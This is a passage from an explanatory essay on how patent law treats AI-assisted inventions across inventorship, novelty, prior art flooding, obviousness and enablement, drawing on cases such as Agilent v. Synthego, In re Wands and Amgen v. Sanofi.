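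South Korea goes further by letting examiners order a correction when they suspect that the named inventor is not the real one. They have had this power since 2021, according to the patent attorney Jo Hyeon-jung's lecture notes on Korean examination standards. If the applicant neither corrects the name nor proves it correct, the office voids the application. Asia Business Daily's *"Strict Confirmation of Inventor Rights" Amendment to Patent Act Enforcement Rules* describes a later rule change that lets applicants submit supporting documents during examination and generally stops them from adding inventors between the decision to grant and registration.

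In June 2026 the Korean office applied this approach to AI in a new guide, which Herald Business summarises in *IP Office publishes guide on proper patent filing in the AI era*. Under the guide, a person who types general instructions into an AI system and files the output unaltered cannot get a patent, and any patent already granted on that basis is invalid. An examiner who doubts that there is a legitimate human inventor may issue a notice of grounds for rejection and ask for evidence, such as a research notebook or an inventor confirmation form. Son (2026) reports in *Korean IP policy for AI-assisted output clarifies the standard of human contribution* that by November the country had new guidance that also covered designs and copyright works.

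A notebook kept during the research is better evidence than a signed confirmation form because it can show who thought of what and when. The form mostly repeats the applicant's claim. The examiner also needs a reason to doubt that claim, and an ordinary application that names one person and describes one molecule offers none. Perhaps a single inventor with dozens of filings in unrelated fields would attract attention.

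These differences may narrow. The five largest patent offices were still comparing their practice on AI inventorship when they met industry representatives in Tokyo in June 2026, according to *IP5 Offices Agreed to Strengthen Joint Responses to IP Issues in the AI Era* (2026), a release from South Korea's intellectual property ministry (MOIP).

### A chemist and forty molecules

Suppose a chemist asks a generative model for molecules that block a disease-related protein. The model returns 40 structures, and she picks two, A and B. She leaves A unchanged, replaces one group of atoms on B, and files one patent claim to A and another to the modified B.

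Molecule A is the harder case in the United States. Under the 2024 guidance, giving the model a goal did not make her an inventor, and picking A from the list probably did not either if any competent chemist would have seen its promise. Her claim was stronger if she had written constraints into the prompt that led towards A or run the experiment that showed it worked. For B, the examiner would have asked how much her change mattered to the whole molecule. Turning a toxic compound into a usable drug would presumably have counted, unlike a cosmetic change.

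Under the 2025 test, she invented A only if she conceived it. She had only a research goal before the model answered, and although she could draw A exactly afterwards, its structure had come from the model. American courts hold that conceiving a chemical compound requires a working method of making it as well as its structure, as the USPTO noted in a 2024 footnote. If the model gave her only structures and she worked out the synthesis, part of the conception is arguably hers. She has a stronger claim to the altered B, because she had its final structure in mind before anyone had written it down, and the office treats the starting point as something a tool supplied.

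German law, as the Bundesgerichtshof applied it to Thaler, is more generous. The court listed starting the search and selecting among the results as contributions that might count. The chemist did both on her own initiative, so she would very likely be the inventor of both molecules.

Daria Kim, whose 2025 article Shchetynin and colleagues cite, objects that the German ruling accepts any human and turns the inventor into a legal fiction. The example of the chemist gives this criticism some support. The German test would probably exclude the chemist only if a supervisor had dictated every step, and then the supervisor would be the inventor.

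In South Korea, A would have difficulty qualifying as an inventor if her instructions were general, because she filed the output unaltered. According to Jo's textbook on patent law, Korean case law recognises several kinds of joint inventor: a person who proposes, adds to or completes a concrete idea; one who gives a new idea concrete form through experiments; and one who makes the invention possible by providing specific means, advice or guidance. The list does not include selection by itself, so choosing two molecules out of 40 might not help A, though experiments could.

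The altered B may also fail under another Korean ruling in Jo's summary, which concerns a person who takes an inventor's work and changes part of it. That person has no right to the patent if ordinary practitioners commonly make such a change and it has no particular effect on how the invention works. Both rulings dealt with ideas that came from other people, so applying them to ideas from a machine is an extrapolation, though it fits the tone of the new guide.

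For drugs and advanced materials, the Korean office will also refuse an application for a substance that an AI system proposed but nobody has tested, because nothing shows that the invention is feasible. A chemist who makes and tests both molecules answers that objection, strengthens her claim to be the inventor, and has a laboratory notebook that records the work.

### Who would know?

An examiner could not judge the example without knowing what the chemist did, and in most countries applicants have no duty to disclose that. Her application would look the same if she had designed both molecules by hand.

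The patent system has a partial safeguard against leaving out human collaborators. A colleague whose name is missing from the form can ask an office or a court to add it, and applicants know this. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that the safeguard fails with AI, which cannot bring a claim. Nobody else in the chemist's laboratory has a reason to complain on the model's behalf.

If a chemist sues a competitor for infringing her patent on molecule A, the competitor has a strong motive to find out where the molecule came from. In an American lawsuit, it can demand her prompts, the system's logs and her notebooks. A timestamped log might show that A appeared in the model's output before it appeared in her notes. But if she had sketched A a week before asking the model for ideas, the log alone would look the same as if she had never thought of it, and only a dated sketch would show the difference.

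Her lawyers therefore have an incentive to recommend keeping good records, but those records will be just as useful to the other side if the model did the inventing. In court, the complete log that proves her contribution to B could also show that she contributed nothing to A.

### Two attempts to measure the human share

Bulat (2026), in *When it comes to the use of AI in the inventive process*, points out that patent protection presupposes enough human participation, but patent offices have no mechanism for assessing it because the criteria for granting a patent concern only the output, not how it arose. She proposes using the existing requirement of an inventive step, with examiners asking whether the output would be obvious to a skilled person who is "AI-equipped". Under this test, if the output would be obvious to that person, no human contributed enough to be an inventor. If it would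 not be obvious, some human must have contributed enough at one or more stages of the process.

An advantage of this approach is that it needs no logs or notebooks. The first half is plausible, since a person contributes little to a result that any chemist could get by asking a standard model. The second half is weaker, because Molecule A might surprise an ordinary chemist with ordinary AI tools because the applicant had a better model, even if the applicant only gave it one vague prompt. Under the American principles of 2024, someone who built that model without working on the specific problem would not count as an inventor, and neither would the company that owned it.

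Shchetynin and colleagues at the University of Turin treat the minimum human contribution as independent of inventive step. They find case law lacking. The only relevant decisions they could point to in 2026 were the DABUS cases, which they regard as too extreme to guide anyone else. They propose deliberately creating better cases.

Under the plan, a group of companies, universities or public bodies would prepare otherwise patentable inventions with different amounts of human and AI involvement. It would file them in several countries with an honest account of how each one arose, and appeal any refusals. In the strict version, the group would rank the inventions by human contribution, from 0 to 100 per cent, and look for the point at which offices start accepting them. A broader version would vary the technology and the way people used AI, but would be less precise.

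Twenty-three young intellectual property professionals, professors and AI experts took part in a survey in August 2024. They read six fictional cases and said whether the person in each met the legal criteria for an inventor.

| What the person did | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT for claims to a very compact folding bicycle | 17% | 69% |
| Then asked for a single frame with a folding fork and folding chainstays | 30% | 35% |
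| Set parameters and ranges for an AI simulation of an air disinfection device | 65% | 13% |
| Selected a solution from such a simulation using additional criteria | 65% | 13% |
| Asked ChatGPT to improve an existing patent on touchscreen gestures | 35% | 44% |
| Then asked for specific edits to the improvement | 44% | 39% |

With 23 respondents, each person accounts for about four percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The large difference is that fewer than a third of respondents would name the person in the second bicycle case as an inventor, while twice as many accepted someone who had set the ranges for a simulation. This is odd because the person in the bicycle case had specified the single frame, the folding fork and the folding chainstays, which set the new claim apart from the first version. Respondents may have been reacting to the kind of tool, since a simulation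 looks like laboratory equipment, while a chatbot can seem to do the person's work for them.

The strict version also needs a scale for measuring contribution, and nobody has one. A chemist who spent a year synthesising molecule A might have done 95 per cent of the work without conceiving any of the invention. The American test depends on whether she had the complete idea, which a percentage cannot show. Perritt's experience suggests that an examiner may also pass over inventorship even when the applicant has described the AI's role. The Turin group would have to find inventions good enough to survive every other objection, and would still depend on someone raising inventorship.

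Their more modest recommendation is that offices publish many worked examples from different technologies. They say the American office has made the most progress on this because it published two examples with its 2024 guidance. The notice that replaced that guidance contains no examples.

### Whether silence pays

Thaler complains that the rules push applicants to conceal a machine's role, and this is partly true for the chemist too. The American presumption already favours her if she names only herself as inventor. If she volunteers that a model designed molecule A, she gives the examiner a reason to doubt that she invented it and gains nothing.

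The usual reply is that staying silent about a machine's role is risky. A court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventors, and American applicants must disclose information that affects whether they should get a patent. Obtaining a patent by fraud is also a crime in Korea. *AI-Made Inventions: No Human Contribution, No Valid Patent* (Yang Seung-min, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, gives the maximum penalty as three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. However, the Korean guide mentions this penalty for applicants who present AI-generated test results as real experiments. The consequence it gives for filing a machine's idea unaltered is loss of the patent.

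American lawyers discussing how much of the patent would be invalid have turned to *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a dispute over patents on cable railings. The owner had not named a human co-inventor and could not find that person. A court can correct a list of inventors only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard, so the owner could not fix the mistake, and the patents were invalid.

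The decision concerned a person left off the list of inventors and did not involve AI. The lawyers infer that a claim devised entirely by a machine would be a worse problem, because there would be no human who could be added to the list, and that one such claim could invalidate the whole patent. The USPTO gave this some support in 2024, when it wrote that inventorship is improper in any patent containing a claim to which no person contributed significantly. But it told examiners to reject only those claims, not the entire application, and American law presumes each claim valid independently of the others.

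Shchetynin and colleagues cite other lawyers who think an applicant can sometimes include a narrower claim whose extra feature came entirely from AI, as long as a person contributed significantly to the broader claim it builds on. On that view, the chemist could safely add a model's suggestion to a molecule of her own. The three scholars knew of no court that had tested either reading.

The threat of invalidity also discourages unsupported claims only if somebody checks the records. For a successful cancer drug, a rival will pay lawyers to read every prompt, so the chemist's employer has good reason to keep her notebooks and to drop the claim to A if the notebooks don't support it. For a minor patent that the employer never enforces, probably nobody will ask to see the notebooks.

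## Novelty and obviousness when machines produce inventions and prior art

Whether molecule A is new depends on what was public before the chemist filed, not on her notebooks. She cannot patent it if a journal printed its structure ten years earlier. If nobody had published it, her claim is new even though a model generated the molecule in seconds. Obviousness also depends on what was already public. AI affects both tests because it can add huge amounts of text to the public record and may bring more inventions within reach of ordinary practitioners.

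### Searching for a plant pot

An examiner begins a novelty search by splitting the claim into elements. A claim to a plant pot might have four: a water reservoir in the base, a wick that carries water up to the soil, a moisture sensor, and a lamp that comes on when the soil is dry. The examiner then decides which documents to search. Patent offices sort them into classes by technology, and this pot belongs in at least two, one for gardening equipment and one for measuring instruments. Within each class the examiner tries keywords and their synonyms, such as "planter" for "pot".

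Suppose the search turns up an old patent on a self-watering pot and a magazine article about a sensor for houseplants. The examiner compares the claim with each document separately.

| Element of the claim | Self-watering pot | Houseplant sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir in the base | Yes | No |
| Wick | Yes | No |
| Moisture sensor | No | Yes |
| Lamp that signals dry soil | No | Yes |

All four elements are old, but the claim is new because neither document contains all four. The claim is probably obvious, though. A pot designer would have had a reason to put the sensor into the self-watering pot, since reservoirs run dry and owners forget to check them.

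Under the American rule, as the USPTO restated it in a request for comments in the Federal Register (2024), a document can disclose something it never mentions if that thing is necessarily present and a skilled person would recognise it. A drawing of a felt strip running from the reservoir into the soil discloses a wick, even if the author did not notice that water climbs felt. A document also defeats a claim if it shows just one thing the claim covers. If the claim covers any lamp, an earlier pot with a red lamp defeats it.

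A single earlier pot with all four elements would prove that the claim is not new, but failing to find one cannot prove that the claim is new. It only makes novelty more likely, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is an even chance that such a pot exists in the prior art, and that a good search would find it four times out of five. If the good search finds nothing, the chance that the pot exists drops from 50% to about 17% (0.1 divided by 0.6). If the examiner looks in the wrong place and would find it only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 47%.

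### Pumps in the software class

Examiners sometimes look in the wrong place for evidence that an invention is obvious. Ecolab applied for a European patent on a system that stops operators from feeding a pump a chemical that would damage it. The operator scans a radio tag on the chemical's tank and another on the pump, and a server looks up whether the two are compatible. In December 2023 an examining division of the EPO refused the application because it thought the system was obvious from D5, an American patent application about a chemical dispenser.

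Two years later, in *T 0610/24* (2025), an EPO Board of Appeal set the refusal aside because it read D5 differently. The dispenser in D5 checks that the right chemical goes into the right container, which prevents mislabelling but has nothing to do with corrosion. The board added that D5 did not disclose a pump, since it moves the chemical with an eductor, a device driven by flowing water with no motorised parts. A designer starting from D5 would have had to add a pump, then think of chemical damage, and then adapt the labelling check to prevent it. Even if each step was trivial, the board saw no reason for the designer to take them. It warned that starting from such a remote document often produces a "hindsight problem", one that the skilled person would not realistically have thought of.

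The board suspected that better prior art existed. The search had probably missed it because the only field listed in the search report was G06Q, the class for business and administrative software, while pumps for liquids are in F04. The board had found a web guide to choosing pump materials for chemicals, dated October 2013, but Ecolab objected that nothing proved the page had been online before the relevant date, and the board agreed that the date was uncertain. It sent the case back for a search that included pumps.

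The poor search first hurt Ecolab, because examiners with no pump document read more into D5 than it disclosed. Once the only objection on file failed, the poor search could have helped Ecolab, because an office that treated the lack of a good document as proof of an inventive step would have granted the patent. The board held that it could not decide until someone had properly established the prior art.

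Better tools may make such mistakes rarer. In October 2025 the USPTO launched a pilot that sends applicants AI-generated search results before examination, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). But AI is also adding to the material that patent offices have to search.

### Publishing everything

People have long published ideas to stop others from patenting them, which lawyers call defensive publishing. A company that doesn't think an improvement is worth the cost of a patent can describe it in a public bulletin, and then no rival can claim it. Someone used to have to think of each improvement and write it down, which limited how much could be published this way.

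The artist and engineer Alexander Reben tried to remove that limit in 2016 with All Prior Art, a website of ideas that software assembled from the text of US patents. Most of the output was nonsense, but the software cost little to run, and Reben hoped that some of the output would prevent real ideas from being patented. A current language model can do the same in fluent technical prose. In an afternoon, it could describe the plant pot with every combination of sensor and alarm.

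In April 2024, the USPTO asked the public whether machine-generated text should count as prior art. American law doesn't obviously require prior art to have a human author, and the office asked whether it should. It also asked how examiners should handle fabricated facts, and whether people who submit documents they know are machine-made should have to disclose that. In an earlier round of comments, which the office reported on in 2020, most commenters saw no prior art issues unique to AI.

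The volume of mass-published text might limit its effect as prior art. A printed publication counts as prior art in the United States only if interested people in the field could find it with reasonable diligence, and the Federal Register notice asks whether the volume of generated text could make relevant disclosures impossible to locate. A billion unsorted paragraphs on an obscure server may fail this test, but this limit weakens as search tools improve. The skilled person is also presumed to know all the relevant prior art, a legal fiction that is even less realistic when no human has read most of it.

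Agilent Technologies quotes several replies to the request in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear a patent dispute. Novartis, the drug company, did not want large generated lists of theoretical compounds, genetic sequences or antibodies to defeat patents if the entries were speculative or did not work. IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, wrote of "prior art flooding". The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried about the cost to applicants of disproving large numbers of documents one by one. Agilent presents industry as united on this, but it chose the quotations and was trying to win its case.

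The USPTO followed its request with a public listening session. The April 2024 notice was not guidance and did not change how examiners treat machine-made documents. The most important developments since then have come from a dispute about human-written text.

### Why an untested document can defeat a patent

A document can defeat a claim's novelty only if it enables a skilled person to make what it describes. Publishing the phrase "a pill that cures all cancers" therefore does not stop anyone from patenting such a pill. In practice, it is hard to decide who must prove that a document meets this standard, because its author is usually not involved in the case and the examiner has no way to test it.

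The Federal Circuit's *In re Antor Media Corporation* (2012) put the burden on the applicant. Antor owned a patent on sending stored pictures, music and other information from a central server to subscribers. The patent office re-examined it and rejected its claims over earlier publications, including a 1988 research paper about a multimedia database that a doctor could use to look up a patient's X-rays. Antor objected that the paper was a plan that repeatedly used the word "should", and that some of its data rates could not be achieved at the time.

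Judge Alan Lourie held that examiners may presume a publication to be enabling until the applicant shows otherwise. He reasoned that the office has no laboratories, and that the applicant is better placed to run an experiment or explain why the described invention would not work. The court already made the same presumption for parts of earlier patents that no examiner had checked, so he saw no reason to treat publications differently.

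He also rejected Antor's specific points. A word like "should" does not show whether a skilled person could build the system, and the law has never required anyone to have built it. The paper mentioned rates of 200 to 300 megabits a second, but it had to enable only what the claim covered, and Antor's own patent described a line that carried 64 kilobits a second.

At the hearing, then Chief Judge Randall Rader was uneasy about a blanket rule. According to a transcript on the patent law blog 717 Madison Place, he worried about a "cursory outline" that recites every element of a claim without a credible account of how to achieve it. Language models are very good at producing such outlines.

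Applicants can challenge the presumption that a document is enabling. In *In re Morsa*, which Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* summarises, the court called the presumption procedural. Once an applicant makes a non-frivolous argument against it, the examiner has to address that argument. An applicant can explain what is wrong with one implausible paragraph, but doing so for five hundred would be expensive.

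### The untested guides

The most recent test of the presumption concerned CRISPR, a method of editing genes. A short strand called a guide RNA leads the Cas protein to a chosen place in the DNA, which the protein can then cut. Cells tend to destroy foreign RNA. Agilent patented guides with chemical modifications that protect them but still let them attach to Cas and lead it to its target. Synthego, a competitor, asked the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel the patents.

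Synthego relied mainly on a patent application that Pioneer Hi-Bred filed in August 2014, less than four months before Agilent's first filing, and later abandoned. Pioneer's application was not published until 2015, but under American law, another inventor's application, once public, counts as prior art from its filing date. The application listed specific modified guides that matched Agilent's claims. Pioneer reported no tests of these guides, so patent lawyers would call them "prophetic" examples.

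The board cancelled every claim, and the Federal Circuit upheld the result in June 2025 in *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp* (2025). Judge Sharon Prost wrote that prior art is presumed enabling, need not include proof that it works, and has to enable only one thing within the claim. An applicant's own description has to support the full scope of the claim, which requires much more. Prost explained that the standards differ because the documents serve different purposes, and that a patent owner, who is asking for a monopoly, should not get a broader one than it has taught the public to use.

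Agilent argued that a reader could not have picked out the working guides. According to Patently-O's *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* (2025), Pioneer's document covered 6³⁹ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10³⁰, and Agilent's lawyer Mark Lemley told the court that it "threw everything at the wall". Prost thought the total was irrelevant because Pioneer had also written out specific sequences. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a patent named hundreds or thousands of compounds and several diseases but gave too little direction for anyone to prescribe a treatment.

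Agilent also said its own tests showed that two of the four matching sequences did not work. The board doubted those results. Agilent's expert had accepted, when discussing other guides in Pioneer's document, that a guide that fails to cut DNA may still attach to the protein and find the target. The claims required only that a guide do those two things.

The two companies disagree about how much the presumption mattered. Agilent Technologies calls it decisive in its *Reply Brief* (2026) and points out that Synthego's original petitions had not addressed enablement. Synthego (2026) replies that the modifications were routine and had been known for decades. Synthego has the stronger argument about the outcome, because the board made its own findings that chemists knew how to make long modified strands and had used the same modifications to protect RNA in other systems. But the presumption let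 Synthego start the case without evidence of enablement, and left Agilent to prove a lack of enablement for sequences that nobody may ever have made.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026 (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Rejects Cert Bid For CRISPR Patent Validity Ruling*, 2026). The denial leaves the ruling in force without endorsing it.

### A list of every cancer drug

Agilent had tried to interest the court with a thought experiment. Someone asks an AI system to list every compound that chemists can currently make and that any academic has ever considered as a treatment for cancer, then publishes the list. Years later, a company spends a fortune showing that one of the compounds works. According to the Agilent Technologies petition, the company cannot protect its drug, because a rival can use the company's patent to find the compound in the list, and the law will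 presume that its entry there was enabling.

Crouch (2025), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*, thinks AI could cause a similar problem on a larger scale by flooding the system with billions of plausible, confident and mostly baseless disclosures. Nobody could sort the good from the bad in advance, but a challenger who knows which invention succeeded could easily search for a disclosure of it.

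This is a real weakness, although Agilent makes it look worse than it is. If the list gives a structure and any competent chemist could make it, a claim to the compound itself is probably lost. A claim to a particular dose for a particular cancer would still be new, because the list contains neither. The list would also be poor evidence of obviousness. In the plant pot's case, an examiner would object that a designer had a reason to combine two documents, but reading a million names gives a chemist no more reason to pick the right one than she had before.

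The damage is therefore mostly to claims on substances, which drug companies value most. It is also worst where a disclosure contributes least. The list did not help anyone find the drug, but it still reduces the reward for finding it.

IBM suggested in its reply to the USPTO that no publication an examiner cites should get the presumption, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Examiners would then not have to work out which documents are machine-made, which people who publish them to block rivals have good reason to hide. But examiners have no laboratories, so without the presumption they would have to argue from chemistry that what an old paper describes would work, and applicants could get patents on things already in the literature by casting doubt on them. A narrower rule might keep the presumption for documents that report a result or give a specific method, and drop it for bare lists.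 Pioneer's document would still be a hard case, because it named specific sequences and described how to test them.

### If the skilled person has a model

Obviousness depends on who the skilled person is. American courts set that person's level of skill by considering how educated the field's workers are, how sophisticated its technology is, how fast it moves, what problems its workers meet, and how others have solved them. The higher the level, the more inventions are obvious. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2007 that the skilled person can also make inferences and take some creative steps.

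Suppose that most chemists working on our example disease now start by using a generative model to find candidate molecules. It seems artificial to judge molecule A by the standard of a chemist who doesn't, like imagining an engineer without a calculator. Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, took this argument to its extreme conclusion in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019).

Abbott reasons that the skilled person should have whatever tools are standard in the field. Once inventive machines are standard, the skilled person becomes someone who uses one, and eventually the machine itself. Such a machine can draw on all the prior art at once, not just the art in one specialty. As these machines improve, more inventions will count as obvious, until all of them do and patents as we know them end. Abbott does not regard this as a disaster, because there is less need to reward invention with monopolies when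 it is that easy.

His view is consistent with his work for Thaler, though the two may seem to conflict. He wanted machines to count as inventors, but he also wanted the obviousness test to become stricter as they improved, so that patents on machine output would not go to whoever ran the most computers. The early part of his argument is enough to support Bulat's proposal of an "AI-equipped" skilled person.

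Abbott's argument is weak where it relies on AI being "standard". Some respondents to the USPTO in 2019 thought that widely available AI would naturally raise the level of skill, as earlier technologies had. Others objected that AI had not reached every field, or that a machine is not a "person" and so does not affect the level of skill. The second objection does not apply to Abbott's first step, in which the skilled person is still a human with a better tool. The objection about uneven use is more serious, though general-purpose models have weakened it.

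Even in a field where everybody uses AI, people use different models. A large drug company may have trained a private model on decades of its own failed experiments. If the skilled person has that model, a university chemist's invention could be obvious because of a machine she could never have used. If the skilled person has only a public chatbot, the company can patent what its own model finds routinely. The public-chatbot standard fits existing law better, since obviousness has always depended on ordinary ability and public knowledge. But an examiner would still have to know which models chemists commonly used in the month the application was filed, and the application wouldn't include that information.

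Some groups, including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, proposed a rule that doesn't require choosing a model. They told the USPTO in 2023 that whatever AI contributes to an invention should count as obvious, or at least be presumed obvious. AUTM, which represents people who license university inventions, argued instead that using AI should not make an invention more likely to be obvious. The Alliance's rule is simple to state, but it would require examiners to know how the applicant made the invention. It would also punish applicants who admitted using AI, and it is hard to reconcile with the American rule that the way an invention was made does not make it unpatentable.

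A better-equipped skilled person would affect disclosure and novelty as well as obviousness. Someone with a good model can fill gaps in a sketchy description, so applicants might be able to write less. A model can also fill gaps in old documents. An entry in Agilent's imaginary list would not have defeated a patent claim in 2015 if chemists could not have worked out how to make the compound, but the same entry might enable an AI-equipped chemist to make it in 2026. Raising the level of skill would then make more machine-made text effective as prior art, and inventors would lose on novelty as well.

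### What the offices have said

In its request for comments, the USPTO raised nearly all these difficulties without taking a position on them. It asked how it could determine which AI tools were in common use, and whether it still made sense to limit the skilled person to documents from related fields when an AI system can search every field.

The office's inventorship notice of November 2025 likens AI systems to laboratory equipment. This suggests, though the office did not say so, that the skilled person presumably has a model, as ordinary practitioners have ordinary laboratory equipment. An applicant might use the comparison to argue that she, not the model, made the invention. An examiner could then use the same comparison to argue that the invention was obvious because any of her colleagues would have made it with a model. Courts may reject both arguments.

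At the EPO, the pump decision of December 2025 applied the familiar standard without mentioning AI. Its reasoning is still relevant because it depended on whether the skilled person would have thought of the problem. AI makes solutions easier to find, but that matters less when the inventive part was identifying the problem. A pump engineer with a chatbot could probably have got a decent design for a tag-scanning system by asking how to stop operators from using the wrong chemical. It is less clear that an engineer starting from D5's labelling system would have asked that question.

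### Asking a model to reproduce the invention

Abbott suggests replacing some of this speculation with an experiment that tests whether a standard machine can reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. This is appealing because examiners already know the solution when they imagine what a designer would have done, whereas a model that has never seen it can try to solve the problem.

A fair test of the plant pot would need a model whose training ended before the filing date. The examiner would give it the self-watering pot and the houseplant sensor and ask, "How could this pot be better?" Asking "How could this pot warn its owner when the soil is dry?" would give away half of the claim. Supplying exactly the two useful documents is also a hint, since someone chose them with the claim in view, so it would be better to let the model search the prior art itself.

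The examiner would also have to decide how many attempts to allow. If the model has a 1% chance of proposing the pot each time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 attempts. A challenger who ran the model 300 times and showed the office only a success would make a rare idea look inevitable. The proportion of successes is therefore better evidence of obviousness than a single success. The pot is hard to call inventive if half of all attempts produce it, but if only one in 300 does, someone still had to recognise it among the other proposals.

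A high success rate would show that a tool of that kind could get from the prior art to the claim, but the examiner would still have to find that practitioners commonly used such a tool. For a chemical invention to be obvious, a skilled person must also have had reason to expect success, and a model's proposal of a molecule does not show that a chemist would have expected it to work.

In the Agilent case, the board cancelled narrower claims as obvious, partly because several groups of researchers had independently suggested the same types of modification and Agilent could point to no document doubting that they would work. The Federal Circuit accepted this as support for a reasonable expectation of success. Agreement among fifty answers from one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among five research groups, because the answers all reflect the same training. Using models from different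 companies would help only somewhat, because companies train them on much of the same text.

A failed attempt proves even less, because the model may have been too weak, the search may have missed a document, or the question may have been badly worded. Some things that are obvious to anyone who has handled a leaking pot are hard to get from a system trained only on text. Applicants could also choose a weak model to produce a failure, and challengers could ask a leading question to produce a success. A patent office using such tests would have to fix the model, the prompt and the number of attempts before anyone saw a result.

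### Why the model must be older than the application

If a model is trained after the filing date, its training data may describe the invention. The application usually becomes public about 18 months after the first filing, and papers, products and news reports may follow. If the model produces the invention, the examiner cannot tell whether it derived it independently or reproduced it from that data. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't remove what it learned from later material.

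Removing Agilent's patents and its scientists' 2015 paper on the modified guides from a model's training data would probably not solve the problem. Other researchers have cited the paper more than a thousand times, and a decade of later work took the modifications for granted. A current model asked how to stop cells from destroying a guide RNA would therefore still very likely suggest chemical modifications of the kind in dispute. Its answer would reflect what biologists know today, but the legal question concerned December 2014.

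No language model from 2014 could have attempted the task, so the test can't be run fairly on patents of that age. For newer patents, someone would have to keep old models working without web access and have reliable records of when their training ended. In its request, the USPTO asked how the recency of a model's information should affect an assessment tied to an earlier date.

Training a model on data from after an invention makes its success at reproducing the invention less reliable as evidence, but affects its failures less. If a model that was probably trained on the patent still can't produce the invention when asked a fair question, that is at least mild evidence that the invention was not obvious, though it may only mean that the model is bad at this kind of problem.

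For an AI-assisted invention, the inventor's log may already contain an uncontaminated trial. The chemist's model produced molecule A before she filed, from a prompt she wrote without knowing the answer, so her log records a trial with the right model at the right time. If most chemists in her field used that model and any of them might have typed that prompt, the log is better evidence of obviousness than any later reconstruction. But A was one of 40 suggestions in the log, so she could argue that choosing it took skill.

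## Enablement: whether the described invention can be made and works

Molecule A could be new and surprising to every chemist in the field, yet impossible to make, or useless once made. The closest check for this is enablement, which requires that a skilled person be able to make and use the invention from its description. Examiners judge whether the instructions look adequate given what the field knew on the filing date, but people rarely try them out.

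### How much experimenting is too much

A patent description may leave some work to the reader. The American test for how much work is allowed comes from the Federal Circuit's decision in *In re Wands* (1988). Jack Wands and his co-inventors claimed a method of testing for hepatitis B using monoclonal antibodies, which come from a single line of identical cells. The antibodies had to be of the IgM class and bind very tightly to a protein on the virus. To get them, a laboratory immunises a mouse, fuses its spleen cells with tumour cells so that they keep dividing, and screens the hybrids for the few that make the right antibody.

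Everyone agreed that immunologists knew these steps, but they disputed how often the steps worked. Before filing, the inventors had tried ten fusions. The first four produced nothing, and the other six produced 143 hybrids whose antibodies bound strongly. The inventors analysed nine of these further, found four that met every condition of the claim, and froze the rest. The patent office's appeal board calculated a success rate of 2.8% (four of 143) and concluded that the method was unreliable. The inventors calculated 44% (four of nine). The court sided with the inventors because it considered it "strained and unduly harsh" to count the frozen cells as failures.

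The judges listed eight factors to weigh: how much experimentation a reader would need, how much guidance the description gives, whether it includes working examples, the nature of the invention, the state of the prior art, the skill of people in the field, how predictable the field is, and how broad the claims are. They gave no formula for combining these factors. A lot of experimentation is acceptable if it is routine or if the description gives reasonable guidance on how to proceed.

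The chemist with 40 molecules could face the same problem. Suppose she tests nine and four block the protein. That is 44% of the molecules she tested and 10% of the list. If she tested the nine that the model ranked highest, neither figure describes the list well, because the other 31 are probably worse. An examiner would need to know how she chose the nine.

### Twenty-six antibodies and a way to look for more

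Enablement matters most for broad claims. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen and Sanofi had each developed an antibody drug that lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. Each company had patented its own antibody by its amino acid sequence, and those patents were not in dispute. In 2014 Amgen obtained two more patents, covering every antibody that binds to certain amino acids on PCSK9 and keeps it away from the receptors. Amgen had listed the sequences of 26 such antibodies, but Sanofi said the claims covered potentially millions.

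For the rest, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, Amgen offered two methods. In the "roadmap", scientists would generate a range of antibodies and find which bind to PCSK9, which of those bind to the right spot, and which of those block it. In "conservative substitution", they would take an antibody that works, swap some of its amino acids for similar ones, and test whether the result still works. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous court, called the methods "little more than two research assignments". According to JD Supra, he compared Amgen's claims to a combination lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions. Such a lock has about 10¹³⁰ settings, so an instruction to try them at random does not explain how to open it.

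Gorsuch relied on old cases. Samuel Morse kept his patent claims to the telegraph he had designed but lost the one that covered every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance. William Sawyer and Albon Man had made a lamp with a filament of carbonised paper but claimed filaments made from all fibrous and textile materials, and they lost to Thomas Edison, who used bamboo. They might have kept the broad claim if they had identified a quality common to those materials that suited them to electric lighting.

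A few examples can support a broad claim if the description also gives readers a way to recognise what else will work. An applicant might argue that a reliable predictive model does this, because it identifies the working antibodies before anyone makes them. Amgen had no such model. The Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* explains that the unpredictability of antibody science was key to the ruling, because researchers could not know what an amino-acid substitution would do without testing it. Amgen's own expert had testified that nobody could yet predict an antibody's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and that doing so would win a Nobel Prize.

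Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI. Their work would not have helped Amgen, because its patent description is judged by what scientists knew when the company filed. A predicted structure also doesn't show that an antibody blocks PCSK9. But better prediction could make a similar claim easier to defend in a later application.

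Faster laboratories might help less with enablement than one would expect. Amgen complained that the lower court had confused enablement with the time it would take to make every antibody in the class, and Gorsuch answered that the lower court had not treated total effort as decisive. SCOTUSblog suggests the problem was that a scientist who set out to make the whole class would also make millions of antibodies that don't work. A robot would produce those failures faster, but the patent still wouldn't show which antibodies to make.

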